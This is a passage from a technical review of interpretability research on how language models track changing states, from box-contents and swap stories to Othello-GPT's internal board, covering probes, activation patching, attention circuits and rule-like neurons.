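The score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the objects in a story are not in the queried box. If a story mentions nine objects and one or two of them are in the box, a probe that always answers "no" is right 78% to 89% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the objects in the box the probes found. At the final "the", the CodeLlama probes found 63% of them, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there. One or two tokens earlier, at the box's label in the prompt, the figures were only 36% and 9%. The model seems to assemble the contents of the queried box only when it reaches the final "the".

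A language model might update its record of one box at a time as it reads, then look up the latest version when asked about that box. Probes applied at the box label in each described change found little sign of this. In CodeLlama, they found 29% of the objects in that box, and 13% of their positive answers were correct. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. But these probes read only the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word, so they could have missed a state held in the middle layers.

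The models also do not seem to apply the changes one layer at a time at the final "the". In both models, earlier and final contents became readable in about the same layers, regardless of how many changes had affected the box. In the permutation models that Li and colleagues trained, by contrast, states emerged gradually over the layers.

These models were not very good at the task in the format used for the probes. CodeLlama gave the complete and correct contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time after one change to the box. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8%, counting empty boxes, but 91.3% when the prompt included two worked examples. The comparison of layers partly avoids this problem because it covers only stories that the model answered correctly. But Tang and colleagues ran the probes without worked examples, and a running state might be easier to find where the model reliably succeeds.

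### An added object is another entry in the list

When the boxes' contents never change, four groups of attention heads find an object's place in the list and then fetch the object. Tang and colleagues traced the heads that CodeLlama uses to fetch an object in the opening description and those it uses to fetch one that a later sentence adds. The two circuits share many heads in the two later groups, which work at the final "the" to receive the object's place in the list and fetch its name. Although the circuits share few heads in the two earlier groups, the heads in the earliest group, which link the object to its box, could largely replace their counterparts in the other circuit.

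Both circuits also send the object's place in the list through the same part of the residual stream. The researchers found the directions that carry this information for described objects, and patching those directions redirected answers about added objects just as well. An added object is therefore a new entry that the model can find in the same way as the old ones, and nothing suggests that the model rewrites the contents of the box.

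In stories with one change to a box's contents, CodeLlama's top choice for the next word was a correct object 91% of the time, but the model gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It usually named either the objects from the opening description or the ones added later, and rarely both.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

A model can't represent a removal by retrieving something, since the right answer leaves the object out. Tang and colleagues compared each object's score as the next word with and without a removal sentence in the story. Adding the sentence raised most objects' scores, perhaps because it made the task clearer. The removed object's score rose much less than the others, so the object fell in the ranking. It fell even when the question was about a different box than the removal sentence, though not as far.

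This way of handling removals gives the right answers in the standard test because each object occurs only once. When an object is removed from its box, no other box contains it, so a model can safely suppress it everywhere.

In early layers, probes could detect the removal at two places in the removal sentence, the object's name and the box's label. When the researchers erased this information at the name, the model listed the object again, but erasing it at the label changed nothing. In "Remove the key from box A", the word "key" gets a tag that makes the model less likely to output "key" later, whichever box the question is about.

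The word order may help explain this. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "key" can't contain anything about the words "from box A" that follow it. A tag at "key" can therefore record that someone is removing the key, but not which box the sentence names. "From box A, remove the key" would be a useful test, because the tag could then include the box.

The tags don't form a running record either. Probes at one removal sentence identified removals described in earlier sentences with about one-in-three accuracy, no better than guessing. In longer stories, the unused tag at the box's label became harder to read, while the tag at the object's name stayed clear. For a move, the model combines both mechanisms, putting a removal tag on the object and a tag at the new box's label that marks the object as present.

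Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that Tang and colleagues checked, including some without special training on code, also ranked an object lower after it was removed from a box other than the queried one. In most of them, the object fell further when it was removed from the queried box. These models may therefore have a second mechanism that takes the box into account but is too weak to override the first. Tang and colleagues did not find the attention heads that read the tag.

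### Three failures that the tag predicts

If the tag suppresses an object everywhere, the model should fail when that object belongs in a box after all. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three such situations. The examples below are shortened, and the correct next word in each is "key". The last two columns give the share of failures that disappeared when the researchers cancelled the tag at the best single layer.

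| Situation | Example | 13B fails | 70B fails | 13B repaired | 70B repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that never held the object | The key is in box B. Remove the key from box A. Box B contains the | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | Box A and box B each hold a key. Remove the key from box A. Box B contains the | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object put back after removal | Remove the key from box A. Put the key in box B. Box B contains the | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

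The first situation is a doubtful test because the instruction makes no sense as written. A person might also leave the key out, assuming the writer meant box B. The second situation has a clear right answer, and the repairs there are good evidence that the tag caused many of the failures.

The third prediction held for CodeLlama but not for Llama-3.1-70B, which almost never failed. Either the larger model takes the order of the two sentences into account, or the later sentence outweighs the tag. Its 50% repair rate is weak evidence because it is based on only about three failures (1% of 300 stories). In CodeLlama, three quarters of these failures remained after the researchers cancelled the tag, so the tag can't be the whole cause. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to determine which of the two changes came last.

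For the smaller model, these results are stronger evidence than the probes. The researchers used its activations to predict how it would fail in situations that the standard test leaves out, and those predictions were correct.

### Updating at the swap or at the question

Oh and Demberg studied four instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used stories like the one in which box A holds the key, box B the coin and box C the ring, and then someone swaps the contents of A and B. At the start, each box shares a tag with its object. A and the key have tag 1, B and the coin have tag 2, and C and the ring have tag 3.

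In a *global state update*, the model works out the new arrangement at the swap, so that its activations now link A with the coin and B with the key. In *retrieval-conditioned rebinding*, the original tags stay as they are, and the model changes the tag that it searches for. If the swap concerns the boxes with tags $i$ and $j$, a question about the box with tag $k$ leads to a search for tag $\rho_{i,j}(k)$, where

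$$\rho_{i,j}(i) = j, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(j) = i, \qquad \text{and } \rho_{i,j}(k) = k \text{ for every other tag.}$$

When asked about box A, the model starts with tag 1. The swap changes this to tag 2, and the model retrieves the coin, the object with tag 2 in the first sentence.

To separate the two accounts, Oh and Demberg changed one word at a time and used patching to find the positions through which the change affected the answer. Information about the object's identity went directly from its first mention to the answer, in later layers. Information about the two boxes had little effect from their first mentions. It began to affect the answer at the swap sentence and reached it through several later positions. If the model had made a global update, the object's identity should also have passed through the swap sentence, because the model would have linked the object to its new box there.

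Patching the full stop after the swap had an effect for only one of the three boxes asked about, the one in the original question, so the full stop doesn't seem to hold a complete new arrangement. The stronger effect at the colon before the answer is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the colon comes after the question and the model should have an answer there whichever method it uses. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra swap as a distraction.

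### The heads that redirect the search

In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads are enough for most of this behaviour. Oh and Demberg replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages and checked whether the correct object still scored highest among the candidates.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
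| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Guessing among three objects would give 0.33, so the random heads were almost useless. In the proposed circuit, some heads pass on information about the swapped boxes and others use it to find the right earlier box. A third group, the *dereferencers*, then selects the tag to search for, and the last group fetches the object.

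The pointer test checks whether the dereferencers select an object by its place in the list. Suppose the right answer is the second object in the original story's list but the first in another story's list. The researchers copied only the attention pattern of these heads, which determines which words they read from, from the other story into the original. If the heads select by place, the model should now favour the first object of the original story. The score of that object rose by 6.79 logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In a control, the other story had different objects but its answer was in the same place, and the score of that story's answer rose by only 0.26. The heads evidently select a place in the list without carrying the object's name.

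In Gemma-2-9B, these heads seem to compare tags in their queries with tags in their keys. Changing the tag in the query moved their strongest attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, and changing the tags in the keys did so in 31%. Changing both, which should restore the match, did so in 12%, compared with 6% for a random change. The effects were small in Gemma-3-12B. In the two Llama models, the effect came mostly from changing the keys, and changing the query as well did not cancel it. All four models may use rebinding, but the evidence for the exact matching step comes mainly from Gemma-2-9B.

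### Several swaps in a row

With one swap, a model has to change the tag only once. With $m$ relevant swaps, it has to work backwards from the last one:

$$k' = \rho_1\big(\rho_2(\cdots\rho_m(k)\cdots)\big),$$

where $\rho_1$ is the change for the first swap and $\rho_m$ the change for the last. Suppose someone swaps A and B, then B and C. To find out what is in C, the model goes from C to B because of the second swap, then from B to A because of the first, and fetches the key. Each step needs the result of the one before. Waiting for the question therefore doesn't avoid the limit on sequential steps, unless the model combines swaps into larger blocks, as the permutation models do.

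Additions, removals and moves don't create such chains when each sentence names the object. If the text reads "Move the key to box B", earlier sentences about the key don't affect where it is now. A model can therefore look up the last relevant sentence about each object in parallel. Tang and colleagues suggest that naming the objects may make models less likely to represent each change step by step, and they see this as the main reason their results differ from those on permutations. In a swap, the text names only the boxes, so the reader has to work out which objects moved.

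*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how quickly accuracy falls as the number of swaps grows. Google's Gemma 4 26B read stories with three to five objects and had to answer immediately. It always located an object correctly after one swap. For an object that the last swap had moved, its accuracy was 88% to 94% after two swaps, 60% to 75% after three, and 40% to 71% after four. It could still report what the last swap said every time, so it had trouble combining several swaps rather than finding one in the text.

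### When the text doesn't name the new state

Correct answers alone are weak evidence of how a model produced them. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested models and people on short stories in which up to four objects move between places. People answered 75% of open questions correctly, and did worse as the stories became more complex. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect at every level of complexity. But the questions asked where an object was, and a model might be able to answer that from the last sentence that moved the object, with the same results as a model that kept a running state.

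In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models texts that repeatedly assign new values to a variable, then asked for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the right variable. The model was almost perfect on texts of the same length without reassignments. In a related test with user preferences, when the model gave an old value, a probe at the answer position could usually still read the current one, and attention had shifted towards the old values. This is what we would expect if a new value is stored in the cache alongside the old ones and competes with them for attention.

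The timing of the competition between old and new values also matters. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key of the latest assignment with the one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the errors when the question came immediately, but only 8.7% when the conversation mentioned the old value again before the question. If the model had determined the current value at the update, a later mention of the old one should have interfered less.

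*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests models on texts that, unlike those above, never state the right answer. The models managed files that could be locked or unlocked, and messages announced that a file's lock had changed but didn't include its new state. The model had to start from the original state and count the changes, as in the parity problem. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it wrote out its reasoning.

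Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers about a lock also tended towards the outdated value. In one test, the model's own earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and a later message announced a change that locked it. The model still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases. It often relied on the last value stated in the text, so the lack of a visible answer did not lead it to keep a running state. However, most of its training text probably named the state, so this test can't show what the model would have learned from texts that never do.

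### A state spread over a dozen tokens

The probes and patches in the two box studies would work best if the model stored the whole state at a single token. Dai and Fan instead patched a whole sentence. They gave Gemma 4 26B pairs of stories about swapped objects that began with the same arrangement and ended with the same swap, but had different first swaps. They copied the vectors for the last swap's 12 or 13 tokens, at layer 8 and above, from one story (the donor) into the other. Since the last swap is worded identically in both stories, its vectors can differ only in the information they carry from the first swap.

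The original text stayed in place, so a model that worked everything out from the opening description and the individual swaps should have kept its answers. Many answers changed to the locations in the donor story:

| Donor's first swap | Answers matching the donor after the patch | After writing back the model's own vectors | After replacing the whole cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different pair | 28% to 56% | 13% to 16% | 65% to 76% |
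| No effect | 44% to 59% | 32% to 39% | 78% to 92% |

The ranges cover stories with three, four and five objects. In every condition, the model still reported the first swap correctly in all 48 stories, so the patch had not simply replaced the model's record of that swap. The model therefore carries forward some of the information behind an answer, and a patch at one full stop could easily miss it.

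The same method gave similar results for counting. Dai and Fan copied the vectors for the last eight items of one list (the donor) into a list of a different length, then added more items. In 10 of 13 cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave the donor's count plus the number of new items. Copying the vectors for only the last one, two or four items had no such effect. Gemma 4 26B gave the exact predicted count in 9 of 20 cases, with twelve items copied, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 7 of 18. A model that recounted the whole list at the question would not have continued from the donor's total. This is close to incremental tracking, although the model could have used the stored total at all the new items in parallel instead of updating the count one item at a time.

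The result for swaps is harder to interpret. Both stories start with the same arrangement, so the patch would have the same effect whether the last sentence held the objects' new locations (a running state) or only the combined effect of the two swaps (parallel composition). A donor story with a different starting arrangement could distinguish the two. The patch also changed fewer answers than replacing the whole cache did, which suggests that the model still used earlier parts of the text. Two swaps are also few enough for a 30-layer model to process one after the other.

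Language models may partly update the state before a question. CodeLlama, Gemma 2 and the Llama 3 models mostly combine stored facts and changes at the end, but the activations they use already contain tags for removals and swaps. Gemma 4 also seems to carry forward at least part of the result. It is unclear whether this difference comes from the model or from the broader patch, because nobody has run the same test on both generations.

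When Dai and Fan let Gemma 4 reason in writing, the patch had almost no effect. They repeated the patch on 40 stories where it had changed the model's immediate answer. The model wrote out the starting arrangement, applied the two swaps in order, and gave the right location in 38 of its 39 completed replies. Here the model did update the state step by step, but it carried each new state forward in the text it wrote.

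## How an Othello model assembles the board

Unlike a story about swapped boxes, which mentions every box whose contents change, a list of moves in the board game Othello gives only the square played each turn, even though discs several squares away can change colour. A model that reads only this list has to work out the rest of the board without seeing the rules.

### The rules of the game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8-by-8 board. Four discs fill the central squares at the start, so a game has at most 60 moves. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap anything has to pass, and the game ends when neither player can move.

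Suppose White has discs on A2 to A7 and Black has one on A8. If Black plays A1, all six white discs turn black. If A4 were already black, the same move would flip only A2 and A3. So the effect of a move depends on the colours of other discs, which depend on earlier flips. Whether a move is legal also depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the last move (*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, 2026).

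Othello moves are harder to compose in parallel than shuffles. Two swaps always combine into another rearrangement, but the combined effect of two Othello moves depends on the starting board, so a block of moves has no obvious short summary.

### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move of a game from the moves so far. The model has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, and 512-dimensional vectors. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square players can fill. A token such as "A4" doesn't indicate who made the move or which discs it flipped.

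The main version of the model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another version learned from about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the main version's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship version's was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a model on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. This excluded a quarter of the game tree, but the model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

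### Evidence that the model represents the board

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, had an error rate of only 1.7% in the seventh layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed above 25%. For the model trained on championship games, the lowest error rate with nonlinear probes was 9.4%.

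*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model records each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player who moves next, so a black disc is "mine" before Black's moves and "yours" before White's. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine this label with whose turn it is. This is like computing the parity of two bits, which no linear probe can do. With the labels mine, yours and empty, linear probes were 99.6% accurate in the best layer.

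A probe could score well even without information about flips. Garg measured how well simple summaries of the moves predict the board. The richest summary lists who placed each disc and how long ago, which amounts to a board where no disc ever changes colour. It correctly predicts about 80% of all squares, but only about 65% of occupied ones. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score each probe closes.

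| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0.46 | |
| Square and move number | 0.62 | |
| The same, plus the last few moves | 0.66 | |
| Who placed each disc and when, without flips | 0.80–0.81 | |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 0.74 | −30% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 0.89 | 45% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 0.99 | 92% |

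The linear probe for black and white recovers no information about flips, but the score of the probe for mine and yours is strong evidence that the model works out their effects. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original studies used, so the shares are probably underestimates.

The model also uses this board. Li and colleagues changed the vector at the latest move until the probe's output for one disc changed colour, and repeated the change in each layer from the fourth up. They compared the model's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. Across 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a single vector for "mine" or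 "yours" at each layer. They also erased discs, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

The model seems to have only one linear copy of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the directions their probe used in the sixth layer and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, the same as guessing.

The model's copy of the board has some structure beyond a separate entry for every square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts that the model combines, much as a language model binds an object to a box. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a probe of this type, with one vector per square and one per colour label. It had little more than half as many parameters as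 an ordinary linear probe and was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the linear probe.

The edits show that the model uses its representation of the board at the latest move to predict the next move. Incremental tracking would also require the model to use that representation to compute the next one, so the edits don't settle how the model gets the board.

### Sixty moves in eight layers

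One result from Nanda and colleagues looks at first like incremental tracking. A linear probe identified which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of 97% in the best layer. (The F1 score combines the share of actual flips that the probe finds with the share of its reported flips that are correct.) When they removed the "flipped" signal for one disc, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. Judged against the board with that disc unflipped, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

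The flipped discs are the difference between one board and the next. A program could start from the opening position and apply these differences one move at a time. But as Nanda and colleagues note, a transformer would need 60 layers to do this, one for each move of the longest game, and Othello-GPT has only eight.

The model must therefore build the board from unfinished information at earlier moves, because its lower layers can read earlier boards only in the rough form they have in those layers.

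These rough boards are already quite accurate. In the lowest layer that Nanda and colleagues probed, the linear probes are 90.9% accurate. Accuracy rises to 94.8% in the next layer, 97.2% in the one after that and 99.6% near the top. On a 64-square board, this means about six wrong squares in the lowest probed layer and one wrong square in every four boards near the top. The probes for different layers also point in similar directions, so a later layer can correct an entry by adding to it. Singh and colleagues cite work by Hazineh and colleagues that found a linear board even in a model with one layer and one attention head, although it was weaker than in deeper models.

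One edit by Li and colleagues also suggests that the model keeps gathering evidence about each disc. They changed the colour of C4 in the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. The new colour held only after they repeated the edit in later layers.

### Finding the empty squares

The model needs only the list of moves, not earlier boards, to work out which squares are empty. A filled square stays filled for the rest of the game, so a square is empty if its token has not yet appeared.

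Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy every played move into the columns of later moves. The vector they write for a played square points roughly opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite. A probe could tell whether a square was empty with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% immediately after it, before the first feedforward network.

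This is recomputation in its simplest form, and one layer is enough however long the game is.

Some heads attend only to one player's moves by reading every second position. They give the model information about who placed each disc, which is as much as Garg's richest baseline contains. The hard part of computing the board is working out which discs have since been flipped.

### A bag of heuristics

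One way to handle flips without finished boards is to use many local rules of thumb. Singh and colleagues describe a rule of this kind from earlier work that they build on. A neuron, one of the 2,048 units in a layer's feedforward network, carries it out in the second layer:

*If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

The labels are relative to the player who moves next, so "yours" marks discs that belong to whoever just played A4. That player must have trapped at least one disc. If B4 and C4 are occupied, they may well be the trapped discs, with D4 at the other end of the line. The rule needs only the latest move and a list of occupied squares, which are both available after the first layer's attention step. It doesn't use the colour of any disc.

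This also means the rule can be wrong. The move to A4 may have trapped discs on a diagonal or along the edge of the board and left B4 or C4 with the other player, but the neuron still marks them as "yours". Other parts of the network eventually outweigh the mistake, though the model takes more layers to reach the right colours.

The researchers who found this rule proposed that Othello-GPT updates the board with a *bag of heuristics* rather than a compact procedure. The bag is a large collection of independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is usually right. As evidence, they observed that the model's estimates for individual squares often go up and down from layer to layer, as they would if fallible rules were adding and cancelling. They couldn't rule out that the model also has a compact algorithm. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters for a fairly simple game,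 and a smaller model might have less room for separate rules.

The evidence for such rules is strongest for the step from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if a straight line of one or more opposing discs connects the empty square to one of the player's own discs. There are 1,036 such patterns, with 15 to 18 for each square. The same researchers looked for neurons that become active when any of a small group of patterns is on the board. In the fifth to seventh layers, 75.2% of the patterns belonged to a group that a single neuron detected with an F1 score above 0.99. Switching off one of these neurons usually made the corresponding move slightly less likely. In the last layer, it made the move more likely, by 15% on average. Neurons there apparently lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because training on random games rewards a model for giving every legal move the same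 probability.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activity from the board, the latest move and the discs just flipped. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most four in a row, so a researcher can read each path through it as a rule. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced neurons that the trees predicted well with the trees themselves, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons, above all in the sixth and seventh layers.

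A finer test distinguished between the patterns that can make the same move legal. If a neuron detects one diagonal pattern, as its tree indicates, switching it off should lower the move's probability when that pattern makes the move legal, but not when only another pattern does. The next table shows how often the probability fell to a small fraction of its original value.

| Squares tested | Fell below | Legal because of the targeted pattern | Legal because of another pattern |
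|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| All 60 | 10% | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| 48 outside the central 16 | 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 48 outside the central 16 | 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons have some of the specific effects the trees predict. But even for the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so the model must have other ways to recognise it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trees with four questions may miss longer rules and that some computations may be spread over groups of neurons.

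These results provide less evidence about how the model tracks the board than they might seem to, because most of the rule-like neurons work in layers where the model has already computed nearly all of the board state, and they use it to find legal moves. Singh and colleagues point out that their method doesn't cover the circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones.

### Averaging a disc's earlier colours

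The *previous-colour circuit* is one proposal for how the model carries disc ownership from one move to the next. In each layer, attention copies every disc's colour from the rough boards at earlier moves, and the feedforward network then applies the flips made by the latest move.

Most attention heads in Othello-GPT attend either mainly to positions an even number of moves back or mainly to positions an odd number back. The same player was about to move at the even positions, so "mine" and "yours" mean the same there as they do now, but at the odd positions the labels are reversed and a head has to swap them as it copies. The attention weights hardly change from game to game and are usually smaller for more distant moves.

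With nearly fixed weights, a head can't search for the move at which a particular disc last changed colour. The extra weight for recent flips comes from the copied content instead. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who made the move, so the "flipped" signal is itself evidence of the disc's colour. The heads turn this signal into a strong push towards that colour. If $c_j$ is the colour recorded for a disc at move $j$ (+1 for black, −1 for white), and $f_j$ is 1 if the disc flipped at that move and 0 otherwise, the result is roughly

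$$\hat{c}_t \propto \sum_{j<t} w_{t-j}\,(1 + \lambda f_j)\,c_j,$$

where $w$ is a weight that shrinks with distance and $\lambda$ sets the extra influence of a flip. This is a simplified picture, because it treats all the heads in a layer as one.

An example with the disc on D3 shows what the average is for. In one game, D3 turned black at position 16. At position 18, the rough board after the first layer wrongly recorded it as white. At position 19, White made a move that flipped it. These are the steps in the second layer at position 19:

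| Point in the second layer | Colour recorded for D3 |
|---|---|
| Before attention | White |
| After attention | Black |
| After the feedforward network | White |

The starting entry matched the final colour only by chance. Attention combined the records from earlier moves, and the flip at position 16 outweighed the mistake at position 18. With made-up numbers, if positions 17 and 18 each contribute −1 for white and the flip at position 16 contributes +3 for black, the sum is +1, which gives black. The feedforward network then recorded that White's move had flipped the disc, mostly through one neuron. Its weights suggest that it responds when the opponent has just played H7, G6 or F5 and already holds C2. All four squares are on the same diagonal as D3.

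A model that copied the board from position 18 alone would have kept the mistake. Othello-GPT averages over about ten moves, so it can correct errors in boards that are still unfinished. As in incremental tracking, the state at one position depends on state information from earlier positions, but that information is incomplete and comes from many positions at once.

The researcher who proposed this circuit tested it by reducing the residual stream to its average value and the signals for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". The attention heads then processed this reduced input, and a probe read the colours from their output. Across 64,000 games, these colours matched the ones in the heads' normal output 81.8% of the time, excluding empty squares. For some combinations of layer, move and square, agreement reached 97%. With only the "flipped" signal, it was still 76.8%, so recent flips account for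 most of the effect. But with only two colours, random answers would agree about half the time, so the circuit only roughly approximates what the heads do.

This is consistent with an earlier result by Li and colleagues, who grouped discs by how long they had been in their current state. Moderately sized nonlinear probes were most accurate for discs that had changed neither very recently nor very long ago. When a disc has just changed, older records still indicate its previous state. When it changed long ago, the record of the flip is far back, where attention weights are small.

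The feedforward half of the proposal did less well when tested. If the neuron for D3 is typical, each possible flip should have a few dedicated neurons. The researcher defined a rule for each combination of an end disc, a direction and a number of trapped discs, then matched neurons to rules by their average activity over 10,000 games. For each move, the researcher left only the neurons whose rules applied unchanged and fixed all the others at their average values. If the rules were right, the unchanged neurons should have flipped the right discs. But the altered network did no better than one with every neuron fixed at its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that much of the network was left intact.

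This is evidence against the simplest version of the bag of heuristics, in which single neurons apply complete flipping rules, but not against looser rules, such as the one for A4, that contribute to a flip without deciding it. The test covered only one family of rules, and the researcher had checked the code thoroughly on only one example.

The same project found that the model relies heavily on attention even in its last layer. The researcher gave the final feedforward network only the outputs of the first layer and the last attention step, leaving out what the layers in between had added directly to the column. The model's top choice was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the intact model. The last attention step can therefore supply nearly all the information about the board that the model needs to choose a legal move. Some of this information may come from the current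 column, because a head can also attend to its own position, so the result doesn't show how much comes from earlier moves.

### Errors late in the game

If the model builds its board from rough earlier boards, the board should be harder to get right after a long game. Linear probes fit this prediction. In every layer, they are very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after it. Average accuracy rises with depth, so the deeper layers presumably stay accurate for longer. A chain of updates would also produce a similar pattern, but with one update per layer, the top layer could track only about eight moves, and the model tracks the board accurately for many more.

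Nanda and colleagues found that even the top layers represent the board less accurately near the end of a game. Early in the game, all 64 squares were right at the same layer as all the legal moves or an earlier one. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough to predict them. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the model has less need for a perfect board at that stage or relies on simpler clues because it can't compute one.

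The model still uses the board at this stage. Repeating the edits on positions after move 30 reduced the average number of errors against the altered board from 1.99 without an edit to 0.11. The model seems to combine simple clues with the board, and the board strongly influences its output.

Cao and colleagues let the model play out 1,000 games and added up the probability it gave to illegal moves. The total stayed low, reaching 7.1% by move 58. This is the chance of at least one illegal move so far in a game, not the chance at move 58 alone, and it averages about 0.13% per move. Because the total would grow even if every move carried the same risk, it is only weak evidence that the model plays worse late in the game.

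When Cao and colleagues drew moves from these probabilities, 115 of the 1,000 games contained an illegal move. The 7.1% figure leaves out positions where a player has to pass, and passes are a known weak point. The move list doesn't mark passes, so the same player appears twice in a row. Garg found that Othello-GPT's top choice was legal in 99.94% of all positions but only 98.67% of positions after a pass. A pass also disrupts the alternation that the attention heads rely on, because a move an even number of places back may no longer be the same player's.

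### Different routes to the same board

Players can reach the same board by different sequences of moves. A model that chose its moves entirely from a correct board would treat these sequences alike. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into two tests that use only a model's predictions:

- *Sequence compression*: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
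- *Sequence distinction*: if two sequences lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are possible from one state but not from the other.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that the usual test, whether the next move is legal, is too easy. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, for example, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, names a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. Only long continuations of a game can reveal that the model isn't tracking the grid.

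Othello-GPT did well when trained on random games but failed when trained on championship games. According to a summary by Cao and colleagues, the championship version would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones.

This is a serious objection to the claim that a transformer trained on games always learns the board. It is a weaker objection to the claim about the version trained on random games, which nearly all the circuit studies examined. The championship version had less than a hundredth of the training data, made illegal moves about 500 times as often, and represented the board less accurately to begin with. When Li and colleagues measured which squares affected a prediction, the version trained on random games depended mainly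 on the discs that made a move legal. The championship version also depended on many other squares, because its task was to predict what a strong player would choose.

The failure matches what a system of averages and local rules could produce. Such a model never has to reduce the moves to a board and discard all other information about them. When two move orders lead to the same board, the order makes no difference if the rules get the board right both times, but rules that are only fairly good can make different errors for each order.

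Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defended the view that language models learn the board. They trained seven models of different types, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2, to play Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models. This makes it less likely that Othello-GPT's board representation is peculiar to that network. But similar features across models don't show that any of the models treats two move sequences alike when they lead to the same board.

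In a follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how models learn new tasks. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a small number of labelled move sequences. A model whose learning is organised around the board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and its labels for different boards should vary independently. Instead, models tended to generalise according to the set of legal next moves, often treating two different boards as the same if the same moves were legal on both.

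In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) accept part of this criticism and offer an explanation. They trained an Othello model on random games and compared squares that affect the legal next moves with squares that don't. Linear probes read the relevant squares better in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. But the model also represented the irrelevant squares, which the probes read better than chance, even though those squares couldn't help with the next prediction.

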